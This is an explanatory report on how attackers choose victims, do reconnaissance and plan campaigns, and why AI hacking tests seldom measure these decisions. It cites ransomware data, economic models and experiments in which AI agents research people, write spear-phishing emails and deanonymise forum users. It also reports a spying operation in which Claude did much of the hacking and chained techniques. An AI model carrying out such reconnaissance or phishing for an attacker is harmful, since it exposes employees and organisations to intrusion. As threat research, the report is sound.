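# Target selection, reconnaissance and campaign planning in AI-enabled cyberattacks, and why capability tests rarely measure them

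## Which decisions in a cyberattack are strategic rather than technical?

The strategic decisions in a cyberattack are whom to attack, what is worth finding out about the victim, which way in to use and when to act. Much of the other work is technical, such as finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and moving from one machine to the next. AI companies and government institutes now test how well AI systems can hack, but their tests usually begin after somebody has already made the strategic decisions.

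A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that an outsider could abuse. An exploit is code or a method that turns such a flaw into access or control. Access means a working way into a system. An exploit can provide it, but so can a stolen password, and attackers often settle for the password. An intrusion is a single break-in, and a campaign is a set of related intrusions that serve one goal over days to years.

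### The attack chain

The best-known model of how an intrusion unfolds comes from the American defense contractor Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the idea of a "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, where the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The military speaks of a chain because a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process. Their version for computer intrusions has seven stages:

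1. Reconnaissance. The attacker researches, identifies and selects targets, for example by reading conference pages and mailing lists.
2. Weaponization. The attacker packs an exploit and a remote-control program into something deliverable, such as a PDF file.
3. Delivery. The package travels to the target. Between 2004 and 2010 Lockheed Martin's own response team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
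4. Exploitation. The attacker's code runs, either because it abuses a software flaw or because a person falls for a trick.
5. Installation. The attacker leaves a program behind that keeps the way in open.
6. Command and control. The infected machine connects out to a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can now give it instructions.
7. Actions on objectives. Only here does the attacker do what the intrusion was for, which is usually stealing data. Sometimes the machine is only a stepping stone to another one.

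Hutchins and colleagues wanted defenders to look beyond individual break-ins. In one example, an attacker makes three attempts on the same organization over seven months. The defenders block the first attempt and discover a previously unknown exploit. Three months later, the attacker returns with the same exploit but packages and delivers it differently. Hutchins and colleagues argue that security vendors who advertise protection against new exploits miss this because "the exploit is but one change in a broader process."

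The model is much less useful for explaining how attackers choose targets. It puts target selection in the same stage as collecting email addresses, and no later stage covers it. This is understandable in a tool for defenders, who only study attacks on organizations that attackers have already chosen.

### What MITRE ATT&CK adds

Seven stages are too coarse for most practical work, so MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of observed attacker behavior. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) places it halfway between high-level models like the attack chain and databases of individual exploits. Its main units are tactics, which are an attacker's short-term goals (such as obtaining passwords), and techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals. The entries come largely from public reports of real incidents,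 which limits the catalogue because most incidents never become public. The part covering ordinary company networks had grown to 15 tactics and 227 techniques by October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

MITRE lists reconnaissance as a separate tactic in ATT&CK and defines it as gathering information that attackers "can use to plan future operations." The entries range from scanning a victim's internet addresses to learning which contractors can connect to its network, who holds which job and what hours the business keeps. In February 2026 the tactic had eleven techniques, but none of them was choosing the victim.

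In 2017, MITRE published PRE-ATT&CK, a companion catalogue of what attackers do before a break-in. *MITRE ATT&CK*, a guide from the training company Infosec Institute, lists "Target Selection" among PRE-ATT&CK's fifteen tactics, along with two tactics for setting priorities. MITRE later merged this material into the main catalogue, according to a notice on its old *Priority Definition Direction* page. MITRE's *PRE Matrix* now has only two headings, reconnaissance and resource development (acquiring the servers, accounts and tools for an attack). MITRE probably narrowed the list because Strom and colleagues want techniques that defenders can detect or block, and choosing a target in an office abroad doesn't trigger any alarms.

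The US National Security Agency's *Technical Cyber Threat Framework* (2018), by contrast, gives several of these choices their own entries. "Select intended victims" appears under planning, and a second entry, under reconnaissance, covers narrowing a broad list down to a specific target. Other entries cover working out what information is still missing, deciding to go ahead, and getting approval from superiors. The approval step fits an intelligence service better than a criminal gang, but the framework shows that analysts can list strategic decisions as separate steps.

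There is also some evidence that a list of techniques leaves out what makes an attack dangerous. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, had banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 of their observations fitted some ATT&CK entry. Yet the actor with the highest risk score, a spying operation that had Claude do much of the hacking, used only 30 techniques, and several actors with low risk scores used more. What set the spying operation apart was that Claude strung the techniques together and decided during the attack where to go next, and ATT&CK had no entry for either. (The catalogue has since moved on a little: MITRE's October 2026 release added techniques for AI-enabled attacks.)

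### The four decisions in one example

Suppose a ransomware group has working access to 40 companies but only enough skilled people to work on three at a time. (The example and its figures are invented.) The group has already completed the exploitation stage of the attack chain 40 times, but it still has four kinds of decision to make.

Target selection is choosing which organizations or people to attack and which to leave alone, and attackers weigh money, effort and risk when they do it. This group has to leave 37 companies alone, at least for now. A hospital chain, a maker of car parts and a law firm all look promising, though attacking the hospital chain might bring more police attention than the group wants. Hutchins and colleagues put target selection at the start of an intrusion, but this group selects its targets after it has broken in.

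The group must also decide what to learn. A week of staff time isn't enough to study the parts maker's finances, trace its suppliers and find out whether the law firm keeps spare copies of its files. Reconnaissance means gathering such facts about a target's people, systems and suppliers, before and during an attack. The strategic part is deciding which facts are worth the time and when to stop looking.

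The group must also decide which access to pursue. At the parts maker, it has an employee's password and knows of a server with an unpatched flaw. The password works today but will stop working when the employee changes it. The server might stay open longer, but going in that way might attract attention.

Finally, the group must decide when to act. Striking tonight gives the company no time to discover the intruders and rival gangs no chance to get there first, but waiting a month would let the group learn much more about what the data is worth.

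These decisions don't come in a fixed order. After a week of reading, the group might learn that the parts maker is close to bankruptcy and go back to its list of 40.

### Why these decisions differ from technical tasks

Writing an exploit, by contrast, has a ground truth, meaning a known correct answer or outcome against which to score the attempt. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart in which getting from a vulnerability to an exploit took about three weeks on average. But once the exploit is ready, its author can run it against a test system and see whether it works.

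The group choosing among 40 companies has nothing like that. Two experienced members could disagree about whether to target the parts maker or the law firm, each with good reasons, and an outsider with the same facts might be unable to say which of them is wrong. The group waits weeks to learn how its choice turned out. If it picks the law firm and the firm refuses to pay, the group still doesn't know what the parts maker would have done. Luck also affects the result, so a failure doesn't prove the choice was bad, and a success doesn't prove it was good.

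The right choice also depends on who the attacker is. An intelligence service with the same 40 ways in might choose the law firm because of a single client, never demand money, and stay hidden in the network for two years. That would be a bad plan for the gang, even though the same exploit would open the law firm's server for either attacker.

In practice, some tasks involve both strategic and technical decisions, and mapping a network is probably the clearest example. An attacker who has just broken into a network needs to know which machines are on it and how they connect. The NSA calls this internal reconnaissance and lists it separately from the research that comes before a break-in. Sending probes and reading the replies is technical work, but the attacker also has to make strategic decisions about which part of the network to explore, how much risk of discovery to accept, and when the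 map is good enough.

*On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, by Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, observes that an intruder starts searching an unfamiliar network intensively only after the first successful exploitation, and that the search can take a long time because the intruder's resources are limited. In the paper's example, an AI agent that finds a password during an attack has to remember it and understand what it might be good for many steps later. The agent needs technical skill to find the password, but recognizing its value is a strategic judgment that requires some idea of where the attack is going.

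As a rough test, a decision is strategic rather than technical if it would change with the attacker's goal. For example, although every intruder on a network would find the same list of machines, the choice of which one to access next depends on what the intruder wants.

### Tests, uplift and the claim in dispute

Hacking tests take the form they do largely because they need a known correct answer to score against. The most common format is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security exercise in which participants attack a given target to find a hidden string of text. Producing the string proves that the attack worked, so a computer can score the test. Missotten and colleagues note that CTF designers make the targets vulnerable on purpose and include explicit hints, which real networks rarely offer. A cyber range is a more elaborate format that simulates a network of several machines,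 where people or AI systems can try out attacks safely. In both formats, the designer has normally chosen the target in advance.

Governments and companies would most like to know the uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with AI than without it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, where AI gives more people the skill for sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where AI increases the scale and speed of attacks. If AI let the invented group work on nine companies at once instead of three, that would be throughput uplift. If AI only helped the group choose three better targets, the group would earn more even though its attacks were no more sophisticated or numerous. It isn't obvious which kind of uplift that would be, or which existing test would detect it. More generally,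 the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) found no widely accepted framework for evaluating what AI can do in this field.

How much the omission matters depends on the disputed claim that strategic decisions, rather than exploit writing, are the bottleneck for real attackers. The bottleneck is the stage that limits how many attacks an actor can complete, so speeding up other stages doesn't help much. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* illustrates this with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords. Even a simple phishing attack involves identifying targets, writing the emails, stealing the passwords, using them to get in, making use of the access and laundering the proceeds. Attackers who automate one of these steps may still be limited by another, for instance because new targets become harder to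 find.

Other work suggests that attackers are limited by a shortage of skill. The security company Irregular argues in *Offense at Scale* that sophisticated attacks need rare expertise, which limits how many targets any attacker can pursue at once. On this account, attackers must choose targets carefully because experts are scarce, and a software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from expert intruders because they have more valuable targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes a broader shortage, since most stages of an attack have needed skilled people, starting with the identification of targets.

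The most direct evidence against the claim comes from GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, a study of malicious programs that spread by themselves. It identifies elite exploit development as the key technical bottleneck for worms that damage data, because that task is substantially harder than the others involved. But worms are close to the worst case for the claim, because they can spread to whatever vulnerable machines they reach without anyone picking the victims one by one. The result may not carry over to a gang with 40 companies and three teams.

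Some attackers may be limited by neither judgment nor the ability to write exploits. In its overview *AI and Cybersecurity*, the Golden Gate Institute for AI mentions attackers who could scale up their operations but hold back because they fear retaliation.

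## How do attackers choose their victims?

Attackers choose their victims in roughly three ways. Opportunistic criminals attack whoever is exposed, such as a company that hasn't installed a security update. Selective criminals look for whoever will pay. Government hackers usually go after whoever holds what their government wants, even if others would be much easier to break into. Ransomware gangs, which demand payment to unlock a victim's files or to keep them private, tend to mix the first two patterns.

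There isn't much research on how attackers choose their victims. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls the cost and difficulty of deciding whom to attack "almost unstudied in the security literature." Most of the evidence comes from police files, criminals' advertisements and leaked documents, each of which misses many attacks.

### Ransomware gangs often break in first and choose later

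Most criminals collect access to badly protected business networks wherever they can find it, and only then look through it for victims who suit ransomware, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency. News reports that a gang "targeted" a company are therefore usually misleading. Singling out one organization from the start brings a much worse return, partly because few victims pay. There are exceptions, such as the gang Vice Society, which kept going back to schools and universities after doing well there.

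*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) compares ransomware to a mugging and treats the attacker as somebody playing a lottery. That seems right for the break-in, but it leaves out how attackers then choose among the machines they have hacked. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that Conti, once one of the largest ransomware gangs, had access to tens of thousands of hacked PCs on an average day, and that its staff concentrated on those that seemed to belong to large corporate networks. Conti often set its ransom as a percentage of the victim's annual revenue. In October 2021, one of its workers told his manager that the gang urgently needed subscriptions to two commercial databases of company information.

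The Dutch police have some of the best data on who gets attacked. Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2022), in *Ransomware*, went through 453 police reports from 2019 to 2022 and kept 353 attacks on organizations. Two gangs in the data show how different the patterns can be. One, eCh0raix, attacks a single kind of storage device and asks every victim for the same sum. Its ten victims had a median revenue of €0.6 million, and it asked for about €750. Conti's 19 victims had a median revenue of about €31 million, and it asked for €6.6 million on average. (These averages are rough, since the initial demand was missing from more than half of the reports.)

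Only 21% of the victims paid the ransom. Meurs and colleagues found no sign that a victim's revenue or industry affected whether it paid, although richer victims tended to get higher ransom demands. Backups mattered much more. Only 6% of victims who could fully restore their files from backups paid, compared with 48% of those whose backups were unrecoverable after the attack.

This is a problem for a gang that wants to be selective. It can look up a company's revenue before an attack, but it may not learn whether the backups work until it is inside the network, or until the victim refuses to pay. Revenue helps the gang decide how much to demand but is little help in predicting whether the victim will pay. The Dutch figures cover only victims who went to the police, so the true share of payers could be higher or lower. Because underreporting is common, *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware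 Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) combines police reports with two other sources to estimate the total number of attacks.

There is also some evidence that gangs prefer medium-sized companies. *STINER* (2026), which extracts information about attacks from posts on X, profiles the Medusa gang in early 2025. Medusa publishes its demands to embarrass its victims. The median demand was $320,000 and the largest was $4 million. Healthcare and construction companies were the most common victims. *STINER* interprets this as a deliberate focus on companies that have money but can't survive a long shutdown. That may be right, but a list of victims doesn't show how Medusa chose them, and the gang might have found more weak networks among companies of that size.

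*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a scenario in which criminals prefer companies with 75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in revenue. The paper's sensible explanation is that such companies may be easier to break into than large ones and may attract less police attention. But this preference is an assumption of the model, so the scenario isn't evidence that real gangs choose victims this way.

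Larger datasets underrepresent victims who paid a ransom. *Assessing and Prioritizing Ransomware Risk Based on Historical Victim Data* (2025) started from more than 10,000 recorded victims to predict whom each gang would attack next. Such records come mostly from the websites where gangs name their victims, and the NCSC warns that victims who paid don't appear there. A model trained on these records therefore draws heavily on victims who refused to pay, whom a selective gang would want to avoid.

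### Brokers sell access, and buyers choose

Many gangs buy access to company networks from brokers, who break in and advertise the access on criminal forums. The broker can be completely opportunistic and leave the buyer to be selective.

Attackers can buy access cheaply. In the second half of 2024, 39% of the offers on three forums cost $500 to $1,000, and the average asking price was just over $2,700, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*, which summarizes research by the security company Rapid7. By comparison, Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023), in *Malware Finances and Operations*, found median prices of $5 and $7 on two markets that sold access to individuals' online accounts.

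A year later, Rapid7 found that the average asking price for company access had risen by about 4,055%, which would put it around $113,000. Rapid7 attributes much of the rise to one forum with extremely high prices, so an ordinary buyer probably didn't face anything like a fortyfold increase. A few very large values also make the average a poor guide to the size of the victims. Cyberint, another security company, reports that the organizations on offer in 2024 had an average revenue of $1.28 billion, yet 60.5% of the listings were for organizations with revenue of only $5 million to $50 million.

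The advertisements are useful evidence of what buyers care about. Brokers quote the victim's revenue to justify their prices, and the security company ZeroFox calls revenue the main factor in the price because it shows how large a ransom might be. Brokers also ask more for victims in Western Europe, North America and Australia. These are asking prices, and nobody outside the market knows how many of the offers find a buyer.

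Still, a rough calculation suggests that most gangs aren't limited by the price of access. If access costs $1,000 and one victim in five pays, as in the Dutch data, a gang spends about $5,000 on access for every victim who pays. Even if most of the access were useless, the total would be small compared with Medusa's median demand of $320,000. The gang's own labor probably costs much more than the access.

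### Why isn't everyone hacked every day?

Many people have weak passwords and never come to harm. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) set out to explain why. About two billion people used the internet at the time, and most ignored most security advice, but fewer than 5% had an account hijacked in a given year.

Most criminals use one method on a very large number of people and keep using it only if it makes money on average. If enough people are careful, the method loses money and criminals drop it, which protects careless people too. Florêncio and Herley call this a "sum-of-efforts" defense. The saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link is true for someone with a determined personal enemy, who will try everything until something works, but there are far too many internet users for each of them to have such an enemy.

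Their best example is the person who uses a dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of people do this, and that a program could find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people attacked. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same account and have to share whatever is in it. An attacker who knew in advance whose account it was could rob it easily, but finding out means researching a million people, which costs more than the account is worth.

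The argument depends heavily on research taking a lot of effort, so AI that made research almost effortless would weaken it. The argument also covers only strangers who attack ordinary people for money. Companies are different because there are fewer of them and each is worth more. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, another paper by Herley, argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs value to be easy to see and concentrated in a few places. Company revenues fit that description much better than private bank accounts.

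### Herley's model of a selective attacker

Herley (2012) models the choice of victims mathematically in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*. In a population of N people, a share d would be profitable to attack, but the attacker can't be certain which ones. The attacker can only judge who looks more promising from information such as a person's address or job.

Suppose the filter leads the attacker to attack a share t of the profitable people and a share f of the unprofitable ones. There are N·d profitable people, so the attacker succeeds N·d·t times and gains G each time. There are N·(1−d) unprofitable people, so the attacker wastes N·(1−d)·f attempts, and each of those costs C. The result is:

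profit = N[d·t·G − (1−d)·f·C]

If an attacker attacks everyone, t and f are both 1. This makes money only if d·G > (1−d)·C, or equivalently, d > C/(G + C). For example, if 1% of people are profitable to attack, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

This example uses invented figures. Out of a million people, one in a thousand is profitable, and each successful attack earns $2,000. The filter selects half of the profitable people (t = 50%) and wrongly selects 1% of the others (f = 1%).

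| Cost of a wasted attempt | Whom the attacker attacks | Gains | Wasted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | everyone | $2.00 million | $19.98 million | −$18.0 million |
| $20 | people who pass the filter | $1.00 million | $0.20 million | $0.80 million |
| $0.20 | everyone | $2.00 million | $0.20 million | $1.80 million |
| $0.20 | people who pass the filter | $1.00 million | $0.002 million | $1.00 million |

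At $20 per wasted attempt, the crime is profitable only with the filter. The attacker misses half of the profitable victims, but attacks only about 10,500 people and succeeds with one in 21. At 20 cents, the filter reduces the attacker's profit, because it gives up $1 million in gains to save about $0.2 million in wasted attempts. With these numbers, filtering and not filtering are equally profitable when a wasted attempt costs about $1.01.

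An attacker should loosen this strict filter as attempts get cheaper, because Herley shows that the most profitable strictness depends on d and on the ratio of C to G. The filter in the example is about as good as the middle one of three that Herley plots, which rates a random profitable person above a random unprofitable one 95% of the time. If the ratings follow bell curves, as Herley assumes, loosening the filter to suit 20-cent attempts would raise the profit to about $1.88 million. The attacker would make only $80,000 less with no filter, so selection is worth most when attempts are expensive.

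The attacker's profit also depends heavily on how rare profitable people are. If only one person in 10,000 were profitable, an attacker using the filter in the table would lose about $100,000 at $20 per attempt. In one of Herley's examples, when the share of profitable people falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the number of victims falls by a factor of almost 24, because the attacker also has to become much choosier.

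A better filter would help, but building one is hard. An attacker needs many examples of profitable people to learn how to recognize them, but when such people are rare, the attacker can only find examples with a filter that is already good. Other criminals won't share their results because they are competitors. Herley points out that even mammograms, after decades of work and millions of examples, flag people with cancer only about 14.5 times as often as people without it. The filter in the invented example reaches 50 times, but it misses half of the profitable people, which would be unacceptable in a medical test.

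Attackers can also run out of money before their first success, even if their plan would be profitable in the long run. If each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, an attacker who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all without a success. Attackers with little money therefore have to be more selective than the formula implies.

"Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" by Cormac Herley offers an explanation for why some scammers send emails that most people would recognize as fraud. The emails promise a share of a stolen fortune, and 51% of those in a catalogue Herley examined mentioned Nigeria, even though the country is widely associated with this kind of scam. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but scammers then have to correspond at length with everyone who replies, and much of that work is wasted on people who get suspicious before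 they send any money. An absurd email puts those people off at the start, which leaves the scammers with the people most likely to pay. Herley derives this explanation from a model and doesn't show that emails mentioning Nigeria earn more.

### What the model leaves out

The formula's biggest omission is the work after a break-in. In the formula, a thousand successes earn a thousand times as much as one, but somebody has to search each network, negotiate with the victim and launder the money. Herley himself argues that turning access into money is harder than it looks. For example, thieves can steal millions of bank passwords but struggle to recruit enough people to move the stolen funds.

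An attacker who is short of staff needs to be selective for a different reason. Under the formula, the invented ransomware group should attack every profitable company among its 40, but it only has enough people to attack three, and free access wouldn't change that. The formula also can't help the group pick the three, because it gives every profitable victim the same value G, whereas the demands in the Dutch data range from hundreds of euros to millions.

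The formula also leaves out detection, since it treats each attempt as independent of the others. In reality, a mass attack is easy to notice, which leads defenders to block the method and rival criminals to copy it.

The formula also leaves out retaliation, such as the police attention that an attack on a hospital can bring. Some gangs claim to avoid hospitals and essential services on moral grounds, though the NCSC notes that supply chains are so complicated that criminals can't know whom an attack will affect. Police action does seem to change gangs' behavior. Tom Meurs, who spent four years with Dutch police cyber teams, found that gangs that carry on after a police operation attack fewer and less prominent victims, according to Computer Weekly. They may have become more cautious or just had fewer people and servers left.

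### Governments choose by what they want to know

The economics of crime explains much less about government hackers, and Florêncio and Herley explicitly leave them out. A spy service that wants to read a particular foreign ministry's emails can't settle for easier victims, and it doesn't need to make a profit.

The i-Soon leak shows in unusual detail how a government's wishes reach its hackers. i-Soon was a Shanghai company that hacked for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. In February 2024, someone posted hundreds of its internal documents online, including chats, contracts and lists of victims. Its customers wanted information about foreign governments, dissidents and ethnic minorities, and i-Soon competed with other contractors to supply it, often for modest sums. The documents put the price of data from Vietnam's economy ministry at about $55,000.

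However, US prosecutors, who charged eight i-Soon employees in March 2025, said the company sometimes broke in on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it had stolen. It dealt with at least 43 police and intelligence offices, and its price for each hacked email inbox was roughly $10,000 to $75,000. Some of its target selection therefore looked like Herley's problem, because a contractor that steals an inbox no office wants to buy has wasted an attempt, just like a gang whose victim won't pay.

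The SolarWinds attack is a better example of a government choosing its victims itself. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps large organizations manage their networks. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an official Orion update. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed the update. By February 2021, the White House had counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the hackers had gone on to compromise, less than 1% of those customers.

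The hackers thus made two choices. They picked SolarWinds because of its customers, then used the hidden code's reports of which organizations it had reached to decide which ones to pursue. Trying a few thousand more would have taken little money or effort, but every network they explored gave another security team a chance to notice them, and a single discovery could expose the update and end their access everywhere else. This happened in December 2020. FireEye, a security company they had chosen to pursue, noticed them in its own network and traced them back to the Orion update.

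## What must attackers learn about an organization, and how much of that can AI do?

Attackers usually want to know four things about an organization: which of its computer systems outsiders can reach, who works there, which suppliers it depends on, and what it can't do without. AI is already good at collecting facts about people, for a few cents per person. There is much less evidence that it can identify which facts matter, and almost none for facts about suppliers.

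Collecting facts and deciding which of them matter are different skills. Suppose a program gives the invented ransomware group the names of all 300 people at the car parts maker. Anybody can check those names against the staff directory. Recognizing that only two of them matter for what the group wants is a strategic decision, and no reference list exists for checking it. The first uses of language models in this field were all for collecting facts. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, investigators had models sort documents, extract names and summarize reports, while people ran the investigation.

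### Exposed systems

An organization's exposed systems are the machines and services that anyone on the internet can contact, such as its website or the login page for remote staff. Attackers start with technical records like internet addresses, software versions and ownership entries. They must then judge which machines belong to the target, which are still in use, and which would give useful access. A mistake may only waste a few hours, but probing the wrong machine can also alert a defender or affect an organization the attacker didn't mean to target.

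Even matching a machine to its owner is harder than it looks, because ownership records are full of messy company names. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to tidy up such names and lists some of the errors. Utah Pathology became Utah Neurological, and Calcium Products became Acid Products. The new names look plausible, so nobody would notice the error without seeing the original. (These are examples of errors, so they don't show how often the model goes wrong.)

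*LLM agents security duality* (2026), another survey, argues that AI agents have made reconnaissance more flexible because they can split it into subtasks and combine live data with stored knowledge. The best controlled experiments are about people rather than machines, apart from hacking tests such as Google DeepMind's, which include some reconnaissance.

### People and roles

Attackers study people mostly to deceive them. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient, using information from staff pages, social media and publications. The attacker has to judge whether two web pages describe the same person, which detail would make a message believable, and whose access is worth having. A mistake can make an employee suspicious enough to call the security team.

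An early experiment automated the whole process. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and asked each for an affiliation and a field of work. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups. The first group got an ordinary spam email, and the second got an email written by human experts. The third got emails that an AI system had researched, written and sent by itself, and the fourth got AI emails that a person could correct before they were sent.

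The AI system searched the web for each person, usually read two to five sources, and wrote a profile covering details such as current projects and colleagues. The researchers themselves judged 88% of the profiles accurate and useful. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described somebody else. The fully automated emails got 54% of recipients to click on a link, the same as the experts' email, compared with 12% for the spam. Human corrections raised the rate only to 56%. The same team published the experiment, with the same figures, in a 2026 journal article, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*.

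The tie with the experts is weaker evidence than it sounds. The experts wrote a single email, an invitation to join research projects in any field, and sent it to their whole group. The AI therefore matched one well-chosen general message, not messages written by a human who had researched each recipient. With about 25 people in each group, a rate of 54% could easily be off by 20 percentage points either way. The participants had also supplied their affiliation and field, which made the right person easy to find even when the name was common.

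The savings in labor are much clearer. Doing the same work by hand for four people took the researchers about 23 minutes of research and 10 minutes of writing per person. The AI system did it for about four cents.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that was less favorable to AI. The researchers ran it as part of the phishing training at a German university with 7,741 employees. Starting with only email addresses, they found public information about 51.8% of the staff. AI models wrote personalized emails to 3,310 of these people. For another 100, a senior researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the email. Most of the others got one of two generic emails.

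| Kind of email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | about 4% |
| Written by a human expert | 54% (one email for the whole group) | 24.2% (one email per person) |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% | not tested |

The rates in the two columns aren't comparable, since the German staff knew a phishing exercise was coming. But within the German study, the human did more than twice as well as the AI with the same kind of public information.

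Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. That probably overstates the effect, because most people who got generic emails had no public profile and may differ in other ways. Among people with a public profile, AI-written generic emails had click rates of 5.6% to 7.6%, depending on how much public information there was about the recipient, and human-written ones had rates of 3.3% to 6.1%. Within this group, personalization raised the click rate by roughly 50% to 100%.

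The people with the most public information were the hardest to fool. Only 6.3% of them clicked on their personalized emails, compared with about 12% of people with less information online. That was barely above the 5.6% click rate for the AI's generic email. If a lack of facts were limiting the AI, these people should have been the easiest targets. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely and strayed further from the facts in them, so the problem could be a failure to pick out what matters. But the drift was small by some of their measures, and people with long profiles may just be warier.

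The models were also very small by current standards, because Czybik and colleagues wanted to study an attacker who runs everything on private hardware. A small trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles. A strong model from late 2026 would probably come closer to the human's results, though nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with one.

For a criminal with many potential victims, the AI is already the better choice. At the study's rates, using the AI to write to 1,000 people would cost about $30 and bring about 100 clicks. The human would get about 240 clicks but need 117 hours. By Herley's reasoning, an attacker has little reason to be selective about targets when attempts are this cheap.

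### Linking online identities

Employees also post under pseudonyms, sometimes about their work, and an attacker who could connect those posts to a name would learn things that staff pages don't contain. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can make that connection. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

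The agent correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

They also compared AI with an older statistical method on a more controlled task, matching Hacker News accounts to a fixed pool of LinkedIn profiles. When both methods were set so cautiously that 99% of their guesses were right, the older one found 0.1% of the matches and the AI found 45.1%. Most of the improvement came from having a model reason about a shortlist of candidates, since AI-based search without that step found only 4.4%. This is evidence that the model can exercise judgment, though only on a narrow question with a known answer.

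The forum users were probably easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide who they are. Results were worse elsewhere. The agent was given partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 33 scientists. As far as the researchers could tell from manual checks, it identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, and it gave no answer for the rest. On the hardest task, matching accounts across Reddit's film communities, AI found only 2.8% of the matches at the 99% setting.

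The ability to give no answer is useful to an attacker, who may lose more from a wrong name than from a missing one. But an attacker can't tell from a correct name alone whether the employee has access to anything worth stealing.

### Invented and stale facts

How much AI fabricates depends heavily on whether it has web access. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Go Online*, asked models from mid-2024 to list the computer science professors at ten leading universities. Without web access, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 1,384 names, of which 795 were right. With web access, an agent based on GPT-4o found 570 professors and got the email address right for 95.9% of them, the office for 91.2% and the phone number for 71.4%.

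These rates are somewhat generous. Kim and colleagues asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if any of the five answers was right. An attacker who got five different phone numbers wouldn't know which one to believe. Phone numbers also change, so some pages the agent found may have been out of date.

Given the same instructions, the two models in this study also made different strategic decisions about when to stop looking. When Kim and colleagues asked for the students in a professor's group, GPT-4o kept following links even when it was unclear where they led. Claude tended to give up if a link wasn't clearly marked, and it failed to get a student list from 10% of the professors' websites.

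Models invent details even when they have true ones. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used AI to write phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, without sending them. The posts mentioned eight or nine distinct people, places and organizations per user on average, but the emails mentioned 17 to 50, most of them fabricated. Only one or two true details from the posts were kept. This was partly by design, since the researchers built each email around a single true detail and left the rest to the model.

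Some invented details don't hurt an attack because the recipient can't check them, but others reveal that the email is fake. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 American workers for facts about their jobs and had GPT-4o write each of them eight phishing emails with varying amounts of detail. The workers knew that the emails were fake. When an email mentioned only the workplace, they said they would click 31.9% of the time. When the model was also given their name, role, duties, a coworker and a shared project, this rose to 43.0%.

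Yet about a third of the workers' comments on personal details were negative, usually because something was wrong or vague. One email told a worker to bring lesson plans, and the worker wrote, "I don't do lesson plans." The workers had supplied the facts themselves, so the error came from what the model added.

More detail may also make workers who don't fall for an email less likely to report it, and a report can warn the whole organization. Among workers who wouldn't click, the share who said they would report the email fell from 37% with the least detail to 28% with the most, and more of them said they would just delete it. These are survey answers, though, and people may behave differently at work.

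An attacker who goes after thousands of unrelated strangers loses only 10% of the value if 10% of attempts fail. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that AI's unreliability therefore hardly matters to criminals. Their argument is wrong for an attacker who wants a particular organization, because those attempts aren't independent. The SolarWinds hackers, for example, lost their access everywhere after one victim noticed them.

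### Suppliers and dependencies

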